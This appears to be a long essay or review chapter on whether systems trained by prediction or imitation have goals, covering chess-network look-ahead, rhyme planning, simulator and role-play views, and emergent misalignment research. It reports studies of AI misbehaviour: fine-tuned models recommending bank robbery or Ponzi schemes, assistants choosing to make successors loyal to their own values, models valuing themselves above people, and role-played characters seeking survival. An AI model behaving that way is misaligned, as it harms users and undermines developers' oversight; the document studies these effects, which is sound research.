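Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that still uses a supervised loss. The learner acts, and at each step the expert reveals what they would have done in the same situation. The loss compares the learner's prediction with the expert's answer, and the learner's own action stays in the record but isn't treated as the expert's. Recorded demonstrations can't provide these answers in general, because they leave out what the expert knew. Adding more recordings doesn't solve this, because when the learner departs from one recording, another that begins with the learner's action may come from an expert who knew something different.

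### Imitators in unfamiliar conditions

Robots that learn from demonstrations have a similar difficulty for a simpler reason. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that a small error, such as a misaligned grasp, can put a robot in a situation that no demonstration covers, where it makes further errors. Such a robot can therefore match the recorded actions closely and still fail at the task.

*Where Success Breaks* (2026) traces such failures step by step in a robot arm trained by supervised fine-tuning. Changes in lighting and background shifted the arm's movements slightly sideways or in depth. Sometimes the gripper missed the object, so the robot never began moving it. In other trials the robot pushed in the wrong direction or narrowly missed the slot at the end.

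This failure may not mean that the robot was only replaying movements, because a robot that aims at the right result could fail in the same way if it misjudges where an object is. Recovery is a better test, because Dung's notion of minimal goal-directedness requires a system to keep seeking a state after something disturbs it. An animal that misses its food, for example, usually tries again.

*NEEDLEWORK* (2026) describes a test of this kind for a method that adds training data connecting failed states to successful continuations. The researchers put each robot policy into the same randomly chosen failure states, and the policies trained with the extra data recovered more successfully. So supervised learners can acquire the persistence that people associate with having a goal, if the data contain examples of it. *Physical AI* likewise suggests looking first at what the data cover, rather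 than blaming such failures on supervised learning itself.

### What behaviour can show about goals

On the historical notion, good performance is very weak evidence of whether a system has goals. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, their supervised network was rated 2299 without search, and a network from Leela Chess Zero, which learned by reinforcement from self-play, was rated 2292. Mistakes can be better evidence. A player that takes bad gambles in proportion to how often they paid off has probably learned from records sorted by outcome, and a defender of Butlin's view could cite those gambles as evidence of how the player was trained.

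For an interpreter, the same mistakes are direct evidence against attributing some goals. The description "It wants a return of 1" predicts that the Decision Transformer will take the certain payment, while "It does what players who earned 1 did" also predicts the gambling. The second description is about as short and more accurate, so by Dennett's rules it is the better one.

Behaviour gives only indirect evidence about what a system represents internally. The chess network switches between winning plans, which suggests that no lasting plan guides it. Its design confirms this, because only the current position carries over from one move to the next. The network could still represent a target within a single move.

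Testing for causal adaptation requires experiments that change what a system's actions do. The slot machines provide one. If someone makes a different machine the best, an imitator that handles its own actions correctly will usually end up playing the new one in its next series of games, because it responds to the payouts it receives. A supervised loss is enough to train such an imitator, and its weights stay the same as it adapts. This challenges the view that fixed weights rule out a goal. Whether the imitator has the goal of winning money depends on whether adjusting within a series of games counts as a change of policy or as part of one fixed policy.

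## What has been found inside networks trained to predict or imitate

Researchers can't tell from a chess network's play whether it represents a target while it calculates a move, so they have begun to examine the insides of such networks. To have a goal by internal representation, a system needs a state that represents an outcome, knowledge of which actions lead to that outcome, and a way to choose actions using both.

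### Goals and habits

Psychologists look for this combination with the devaluation test. A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets and learns that pulling a chain sometimes yields sugar water. It then comes to dislike the pellets. The experimenters deliver no food during the test, because if pellets still arrived, the rat could learn from the test itself that pressing has unpleasant results. The rat can therefore avoid the lever only by combining two things it learned separately, that the lever yields pellets and that pellets are bad.

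Suppose the lever delivers pellets half the time, the chain delivers sugar water half the time, and the rat values pellets at 10 and sugar water at 8. A goal-directed rat calculates 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the lever and 0.5 × 8 = 4 for the chain, so it presses the lever. When pellets become worthless, the same calculation gives 0 and 4, so the rat switches to the chain. A habitual rat has stored only the original results, 5 and 4, so it keeps pressing the lever.

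Dung requires this kind of calculation for a high level of goal-directedness, but not for the minimal level that bacteria reach. DQN has a goal under the historical notion because of how it was trained, but it resembles the habitual rat, as the Q-learner in the maze does. The historical and representational notions can therefore disagree even about reinforcement learners.

Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that search forward with a model of their environment act for reasons. Such a system represents which states follow from which actions, and how valuable those states are. Given its goals, these facts count in favour of one action over another, and the system chooses on the basis of them.

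Dung replies that this describes goal-directed control, and that philosophers usually require more than this for a system to act for reasons. The brain also calculates the results of possible movements, but a person can't notice or reflect on these calculations, and we would hesitate to call them the person's reasons. Dung suggests that to act for reasons, a system needs beliefs that it can combine with different motives, and perhaps the ability to recognise its reasons as reasons and reject them. Butlin grants that many philosophers require more.

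Butlin's argument depends mostly on what happens when a system chooses, and a network trained on correct answers could also represent where its actions lead and choose accordingly. But the argument assumes that the system already has goals, and on Butlin's 2022 account, those come from learning from consequences. Anyone who rejects that account has to find the goal in the network itself, in a state that gives one outcome more weight than another.

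### Reading and changing internal states

The simplest tool for finding such states is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a well-known 2023 study in which Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but probes could still classify each square as black, white or empty from its activations, with an error rate of 1.7%.

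This is good evidence of a world model, meaning an internal representation of the current situation. But it doesn't show whether the network has a goal, because the same representation of the board would be useful to a player trying to win, a player trying to lose, and a predictor that only has to list legal moves.

A probe may also predict future outputs that the model has not planned. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict many future outputs of a model that simply counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting needs no plan. They call an internal state planning only if it causes a particular later output (forward planning) and also causes the model to write something beforehand that prepares for that output (backward planning).

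The second requirement resembles the devaluation test. If researchers change the state that represents an outcome, the system should switch to means that suit the new outcome. If only the final step changes, the state might just be an early representation of that step.

A system that passes may still have only the near goal of getting its next output right. Chess is a good place to look for a distant goal because the later states are board positions and the best line of play is undisputed.

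### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess engine in which a neural network guides a search program. The engine plays games against itself, and for each position the network learns to predict how often the search examined each move and who eventually won. As in supervised learning, the loss compares the network's outputs with given answers, but these answers come from the engine's own games.

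*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a version of the network that was trained on searches guided by an earlier network. Its own moves never influenced the positions it trained on, so in effect it learned to imitate a program that searches. Without the search program, the network chose each move in a single pass through its 15 layers and still reached a Lichess rating of over 2600.

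The study used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should represent something about h4 while it is still choosing the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues altered each position slightly, in a way that changed the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into a run on the original. In the tenth layer, copying those for the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example) reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.

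They also traced how this information reached the decision. An attention head moves information between parts of the input, which in Leela are squares. One head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Cutting that connection lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads followed the moves of particular pieces and seemed to compute, for example, what a rook on h4 would attack. A probe predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

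This is strong evidence that a network can learn to look ahead by matching given answers. Jenner and colleagues note that the supervised network of Ruoss and colleagues is similar to Leela in design and strength, so it may look ahead too. But Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play in each puzzle, and did not test whether Leela compares several lines and picks the best.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found traces of the fifth move and weaker traces of the seventh. In 609 puzzles with alternative lines of play, disrupting the squares that mattered to one line often led the network to choose the other. This resembles the rat that turns from the lever to the chain, except that Cruz interfered with a line of play, not with the value of its outcome.

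### When look-ahead loses to caution

Look-ahead does not always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would have played if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the middle layers favoured the correct move but the final output was a different one. Many of the solutions involved giving up a piece, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

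The look-ahead mechanism worked normally in these puzzles, but the late layers shifted towards safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong. The training objective did not require this caution. In these positions, the search that supplies Leela's training targets would have spent 93.1% of its computation on the correct move, but such positions had probably never come up in training.

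Leela also has a second output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of these puzzles, this output gave a higher estimate for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move Leela chose. The output that picks moves and the one that evaluates positions can therefore conflict. This does not mean that the network preferred one move and played another, because estimating the chance of winning after each move takes a separate pass. A goal by internal representation requires the value of an outcome to guide the choice, and here a general tendency towards safe moves was stronger. In the psychologists' terms, Leela seems to combine some goal-directed control with a good deal of habit.

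None of these experiments changed what Leela treats as a win. Researchers could look for an internal state that marks a position as won, reverse its effect, and see whether the network starts to steer towards being checkmated. If it did, the case that Leela has a goal about later positions would be much stronger. If it merely played worse, Leela might look ahead only to predict which move the search would select, without separately valuing a win.

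### Optimisation inside a single pass

Some transformers perform a kind of optimisation while processing an input, though the known examples are much simpler than the inner optimisers that worry Hubinger and colleagues. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues described one of these examples in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023).

Suppose the input lists some pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), followed by a new number x for which the network has to supply the matching y. One method is to assume that y = wx, start with w at zero, and take one gradient step to reduce the squared error on the listed pairs. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors and the step size is η, the step gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction is

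η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

A simplified attention layer can calculate exactly this. It compares the new input with each earlier input and adds up the earlier answers, weighting each by how well its input matches the new one. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3 and a step size of 0.2, the result is 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6, which is correct because each y is twice its x.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained networks of such layers on many small problems of this kind, and the networks learned to make nearly the same predictions as gradient descent. They later reported similar procedures in transformers trained to predict the next element of a sequence. The network's weights stay fixed while it processes an input, and w exists only during that processing. This helps explain how a system with fixed weights can keep learning, as the slot-machine imitator does.

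It is much less clear that such a network has a goal. The procedure reduces the error on the listed pairs, but the error appears nowhere in the formula, so the network need not contain any state that represents low error. The network also uses the procedure only to produce its next answer. Jenner and colleagues regard this kind of learning as quite different from look-ahead, because it works out a rule from past examples instead of considering the consequences of future actions. An optimiser can therefore lack two of the things that make inner optimisers worrying, a representation of an outcome and an aim that concerns what happens later.

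### Preparing for later words

Preparing for the future would be easier to explain in language models, because training can shape a transformer's internal states at one word to help with later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways this could happen. In pre-caching, the model calculates something useless for the present word because it will help with a later one. In breadcrumbs, the calculations that are best for the present word also happen to help with later ones.

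To separate the two, researchers trained "myopic" models, in which the loss on a later word could not adjust the calculations at earlier words. These models could still use earlier states when predicting later words, but training never shaped those states for that purpose.

Wu and colleagues first tried an artificial task in which 30% of the answers depended on the sines of numbers from the previous ten steps. Ordinary models calculated each sine when the number arrived, before it was needed, and reached a loss of 0.003. Myopic models reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 that always answering zero would give. So transformers can learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

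It mattered far less on ordinary English. Researchers trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, and measured the average loss per token (a word or part of a word).

| Version of GPT-2 | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier words | 5.33 |

Access to earlier words lowered the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic model, which did not prepare for later words. Wu and colleagues found that such preparation, which they call pre-caching, mattered more in larger models, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion weights.

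*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also reports evidence for the breadcrumbs explanation. In Google's open model Gemma 2, features that training had shaped for later words contributed less to predicting the next few words than features that served the current word. How far ahead a model prepares depends on what it learns to predict. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on strings from an artificial grammar encoded mainly the next few symbols, while models trained to find paths encoded much more about later steps.

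Even pre-caching need not involve a goal. A model that calculates a sine early is storing an intermediate result for later use, and it can do this without representing the output that the result will help produce.

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse is a better test, because a writer who wants to end a line on a certain word has to lead up to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's chatbot model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

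Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the choice of the word "like", through features for making comparisons. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different kind of line that led up to "habit".

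This fairly closely matches the devaluation test. When the researchers made one outcome unavailable, the model switched to another and changed the intermediate words to fit. In a further test on 25 poems, they added a feature for an unrelated word such as "green", and the new line ended with that word 70% of the time. However, Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model had also been trained further after learning to predict text, so the result doesn't show that prediction alone produces such plans.

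Base models provide that evidence. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, many of them base models. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to a single position at the end of a new first line. This generally changed both the rhyme and the words before it. Without steering, one Gemma model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "light", it wrote about soaring "bathed in a golden light".

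Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in the second line prepared for the rhyme by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to supply the missing word. It chose the intended rhyme more often than chance, although nothing in its input required a rhyme. The same was true of lines written under steering. The effect was weaker in small models and stronger in models with further training, but it was also present in base models.

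Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion about the Qwen-3 family. In simple sentences, they found planning over a very short distance. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model they studied this way, with 14 billion weights, activated features for "accountant" and therefore wrote "an" instead of "a". Removing those features made it choose "an" less reliably. In couplets, steering changed the rhyme in the larger models. But with the steering still on, a model was as likely to reach the new rhyme from its original line as from the steered line. The steered line had therefore not prepared for the new rhyme any better.

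Differences in how the two teams steered their models may explain part of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen adjusted individual rhyme features, but their method for finding these features missed some. Maar and colleagues shifted everything that distinguished one rhyme from another on average. Hanna and Ameisen also saw signs of backward planning in their larger models, sometimes for short phrases such as "in the night". Together, the results suggest that planning a few words ahead is common in text predictors, and that planning a whole line is weaker and depends on the size of the model.

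In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) looked for a stored plan for the next rhyme at the line break in four base models with at most 2.6 billion weights, and found none. In one test, a word added at the line break became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases and left the rhyme unchanged. Replacing the model's entire state at the line break with its state from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

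This result can be reconciled with the others. Maar and colleagues could steer every model they tested at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break was clearly effective only in two larger Gemma models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise found that information about the coming rhyme appears at the line break as models get larger. Small models may therefore carry the rhyme forward from that last word without using the line break. Jacopin presents the result as a limit on where the original finding applies, not as a refutation.

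A planned rhyme meets much of what the representational notion requires. An internal state represents a later output and, in the clearest cases, guides the choice of words that lead to it. But that output is part of the model's own text, and the plan ends with the line. Plans are also hard to distinguish from forecasts in a text predictor. If a model predicts that a line will end in "rabbit", it will also predict words that lead up to "rabbit", and when people use it to write, it writes the words it predicts. The forecast then guides the writing as an intention would, but without any sign that the model values rhyming or would take steps outside the text to produce a rhyme.

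Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the way models learn to predict text may limit how much they plan. If a model fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model continues as if it had planned correctly. Training penalizes the one wrong word, but the model never has to complete a sentence that its own mistake has spoiled. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan when models train on their own output, as in some kinds of reinforcement learning.

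## Evidence from language models

The people who wrote the text that language models are trained on had aims, such as selling a car or winning an argument, and those aims shaped the words they chose. A model can predict such text better if it keeps track of what the writer wanted. This does not settle whether the model ever comes to have aims of its own.

### Modelling an agent and being one

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the likely author of the text so far, and that these representations shape what the models write next.

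Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia whose authors are split equally into three types. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, even where the two contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without identifying their authors, and trained a small network only to predict the text. When the network wrote articles, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted a type B author, and the rest fitted only type O. A probe of the network's internal state at the fifth word or symbol of an article identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for type A articles, it produced type A statements 89% of the time.

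So an internal state represented a kind of author and guided the writing. But the network as a whole didn't hold type A beliefs, since its next article might well contradict them. Andreas concludes that the network is not an agent, although the right internal state makes it write like one.

In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. Its value distinguished favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit at a high value made the network write praise, and fixing it at a low value made it write complaints. Since the network could just as easily be made to write either, it is hard to say that it wants to write one of them.

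Prompts can also change the apparent goal. Lin and colleagues asked language models, most of them base models, questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. This rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful professor, and fell below 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts included information about the questions. Depending on the prompt, the same weights could therefore produce answers like those of an author who wanted to inform people or of one who didn't.

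### Simulators and role play

If a base model can write in the voices of many different people, we might ascribe goals to the people it portrays but not to the model. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) develop this idea in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, taking it from a 2022 essay by a writer known as Janus. They call the base model, together with the procedure that picks each word, a simulator, and the characters it produces simulacra. A character can seem to want things, but in their view the simulator has no beliefs or goals.

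"Role play with large language models" (Shanahan et al., 2023) compares the character a chatbot plays to the hidden object in a game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object at the start and sticks to it. A chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and names an object only when the other player gives up. If the player has it generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan et al. argue that a model similarly doesn't commit to one character in advance, but narrows the range of possible characters as the conversation goes on.

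This is a good reason to doubt that a base model has one goal behind all its conversations. Some things can still be settled inside the model before they appear in the text, since models sometimes represent a rhyme before writing the words that lead to it. An interpretationist who accepts goals that last for one conversation can also ascribe them to a character. If a model is playing a dishonest car dealer, we can predict what it will tell a buyer who doesn't know the car's age by assuming that the dealer wants to hide it.

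Shanahan and colleagues don't find role play very reassuring, because a model with access to email or a bank account could do real damage while playing a character that wants to survive, and science fiction has many such characters. Their argument concerns base models, and they say that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after fine-tuning by reinforcement learning.

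### Routes from prediction to goals

Imitating a character is one of several ways in which a text predictor might come to behave as if it had goals:

1. **Imitation.** The model continues a text as someone with goals would.
2. **Conditioning on outcomes.** Someone asks the model what must have happened at seven o'clock for a certain result to follow at eight, and then acts on the answer. This resembles asking a Decision Transformer for a score.
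3. **Reasoning in the service of prediction.** A model has to "decide" what to calculate and what to remember. A very capable one might do this by working out which choice would lead to better predictions, and might then apply the same kind of reasoning elsewhere.
4. **Fine-tuning.** Further training, especially with rewards, strengthens one of these tendencies or creates a new one.
5. **An outer program.** Software asks the model to predict the results of several actions and carries out the one with the best prediction.

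Imitation is easy to observe, and it poses little danger if the person imitated has good aims. Reasoning used to make predictions is the most speculative route, but it would be the hardest to detect if it led to an inner optimiser that gives accurate answers in order to achieve another aim. Most of the available experiments are on imitation and fine-tuning.

### Changing what the training text says about AI

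If a model's apparent goals come from the characters in its training text, changing the text should change the goals. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this with four language models, each with 6.9 billion weights, whose training text differed in what it said about AI. The first model was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's.

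The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the assistant's own values. Choosing its own values is the bad choice, and it would help an AI with almost any aims of its own. The artificial documents covered the scenarios from articles but not those from textbooks.

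| Training text | Bad choices, article scenarios | Bad choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

These results are for base models, so they show what text prediction can do without fine-tuning. A model that picked at random would make the bad choice half the time, so 45% and 51% are weak evidence of any inclination. The 9% and 6% figures are much further from chance, and the 6% figure shows that the effect extended to scenarios the documents had not described.

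Some of the difference survived further training. The researchers fine-tuned all four models on conversations, and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the bad choice in 34% of the article scenarios, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. But the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

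Tice and colleagues say their questions measure how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. The model only chose between two options and never had to pursue anything over several steps, so the experiment can't distinguish a prediction about an assistant from a goal. It does show that text prediction alone can determine which goals the assistant appears to have.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

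In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of supervised fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour far beyond the task it covered. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

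The flawed code was not enough by itself to produce the broader effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control in which the requests framed nearly identical code as material for a security course, and fine-tuning on this version largely avoided the effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that fine-tuning on secure code didn't produce it either.

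Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, obtained the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions in each field, with either correct or incorrect answers, and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. Only the incorrect answers made the model misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

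GPT-4o had already had training beyond text prediction, so these experiments don't show what supervised learning does by itself. But Owain Evans, a member of the original team, reported in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the effect also occurs in base models. Training a base model and then fine-tuning it on recorded answers involves no rewards at any stage, so the broad change in behaviour doesn't require the learning from consequences that Butlin considers necessary for a goal.

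The strength of the effect varies widely. The most affected open model in the original study, a version of Qwen-Coder-32B, gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time, according to *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. The models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early usually avoided the problem. But model size isn't the only factor. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports had a stronger effect than training on insecure code.

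For an interpretationist, the model's answers on topics unrelated to coding matter more than the code. "It learned to write insecure code" doesn't predict advice to rob a bank, whereas "it answers as a malicious person would" predicts both the code and the advice. The second description satisfies Dennett's rules of economy, but it describes a character more than a goal. A model that recommends a robbery in one reply has not tried to bring one about. It would show a distant goal only if it kept working towards some harmful result after its first attempt failed.

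### Explaining the change by character

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which, like a transcoder, breaks activations down into features. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled the misalignment. In ordinary text, the strongest is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed such answers.

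One hypothesis is that a model learns many characters from its original training text. When it then trains on bad advice, relying on a character who would give such advice lowers the loss. The model also takes on that character's other traits, although the fine-tuning examples never required them.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), developed at Anthropic, generalises this explanation. On this account, text prediction teaches a model to simulate many characters, and further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give the answer it contains.

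Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the model's odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is honest rather than malicious, and that a malicious assistant is 50 times as likely to insert a security flaw into someone's code. After one example of such a flaw, the odds of honesty fall to about 2 to 1. After two, malice is about 25 times as likely as honesty. But if the user has asked for insecure code to use in a course, an honest assistant is about as likely to supply it as a malicious one, so the odds stay at 99 to 1. Real training changes a model much more gradually, but the same reasoning would explain why nearly identical code had such different effects.

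Other experiments support the claim that the characters exist before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in the original model's activations that four unrelated kinds of harmful data share. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could also predict from a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning how badly it would answer particular questions afterward.

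The Assistant seems to have similar origins. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the activations of two chat models that corresponds to acting as an assistant. When steered in that direction, the matching base models tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of people and mentioned spiritual or religious purposes less often. This suggests that much of the Assistant's character comes from people in the training text, and that further training adds details such as being an AI.

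How a model encounters a character also matters. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning on harmful documents written by people didn't reliably cause broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did. Perhaps the model learns only about the author from a harmful document, but learns about the Assistant from a harmful answer given in the Assistant's place. Documents can still influence the Assistant if they describe it, as those used by Tice and colleagues did. Marks and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a model was trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had never been trained on an example of Pangolin doing so.

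*Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead attributes the effect to fine-tuning weakening a model's safety training. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that the training broke the controls on GPT-4o and exposed the text predictor underneath. This can't be the whole explanation, because base models have no such controls to lose. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds to the character explanation, proposing that harmful fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart.

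If fine-tuning only changes which character a model plays, it should be easy to change the character back. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that the repair can be incomplete. After fine-tuning on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, a model gave misaligned answers to only 0.1% of the standard questions. It still occasionally gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the original coding data, so the malicious character had become harder to evoke but had not disappeared.

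The role-play view needs some revision. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) observes that characters are short-lived on the simulator view, whereas a chat model's Assistant is a privileged character that behaves more consistently across conversations. If the Assistant had a goal, that goal could therefore outlast a single conversation, even if the model learned it by imitation.

### Using abilities for a given goal

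A consistent character may still put little effort into reaching a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully a model uses its abilities for a goal that someone gives it. Their score is

(R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀)

where R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R\* is the result the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. They estimate R\* by testing the model separately on each part of the task.

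In one task, the model has to choose two blocks that make the tallest tower. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10%. Suppose random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, the model's skill at measuring would allow 16.2 cm, and it achieves 15.9 cm. Its score is its gain over random choice divided by the gain its measuring skill would allow, which is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow.

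The researchers tested eight commercial chat models in March and April 2025, all of which had been trained well beyond text prediction. Most didn't fully use their abilities, even with no more than five blocks. They often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Prompts that urged the models to try hard helped only somewhat. The scores were fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests they reflect a general tendency in each model.

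This measure requires separate evidence of what a system can do. If we judged a panda classifier's ability only by how often it labels pandas correctly, its actual result would equal its best possible result and it would automatically score 1. The measure also uses a goal given in the prompt, so it shows how well a model takes up other people's goals, but not whether it has goals when the prompt gives it none. The study includes no base models, so we can't tell how much of this tendency comes from text prediction.

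### Consistent preferences

One way to look for goals that nobody has put in the prompt is to ask a model what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, drew up 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave 23 language models many pairs of these outcomes and asked which they would prefer, A or B, putting each pair in both orders. They then fitted an average utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that the probability of choosing x over y is

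Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the other outcome has 0.4, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 73% of the time.

Larger models had more consistent preferences. A model's preferences form a cycle when it prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of all groups of three options, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models in a meaningful sense, and that in some of them an AI values itself above people.

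These utilities are more informative than the ones in Shah's construction. There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, and the fitted model uses only 1,000 numbers, so it can't simply list the choices. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) had already argued that rational agents need not have coherent preferences, and that coherence alone is not informative. A language model that can put any two words in alphabetical order will never produce a cycle, but it doesn't prefer the words that come first. Similarly, a language model that has learned how a typical assistant would rank outcomes could report that ranking consistently without caring about the outcomes. Larger models would be better at this too, so the improvement with size fits both explanations.

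Asking each question with the outcomes in both orders can hide some inconsistency. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time, so the method would record it as indifferent. The models also only had to answer with a letter, so their choices had no consequences. To show that the preferences are goals, researchers would need to find that they guide what a model does when its choices have consequences.

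### Whether the model shares the Assistant's preferences

Marks and colleagues report a test that comes closer to this and compares a chat model with its base model. They wrote messages in which a user promises to set one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. In one message, heads means a simple probability problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to like, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. The message stops just before the result, and the model continues it in the user's place.

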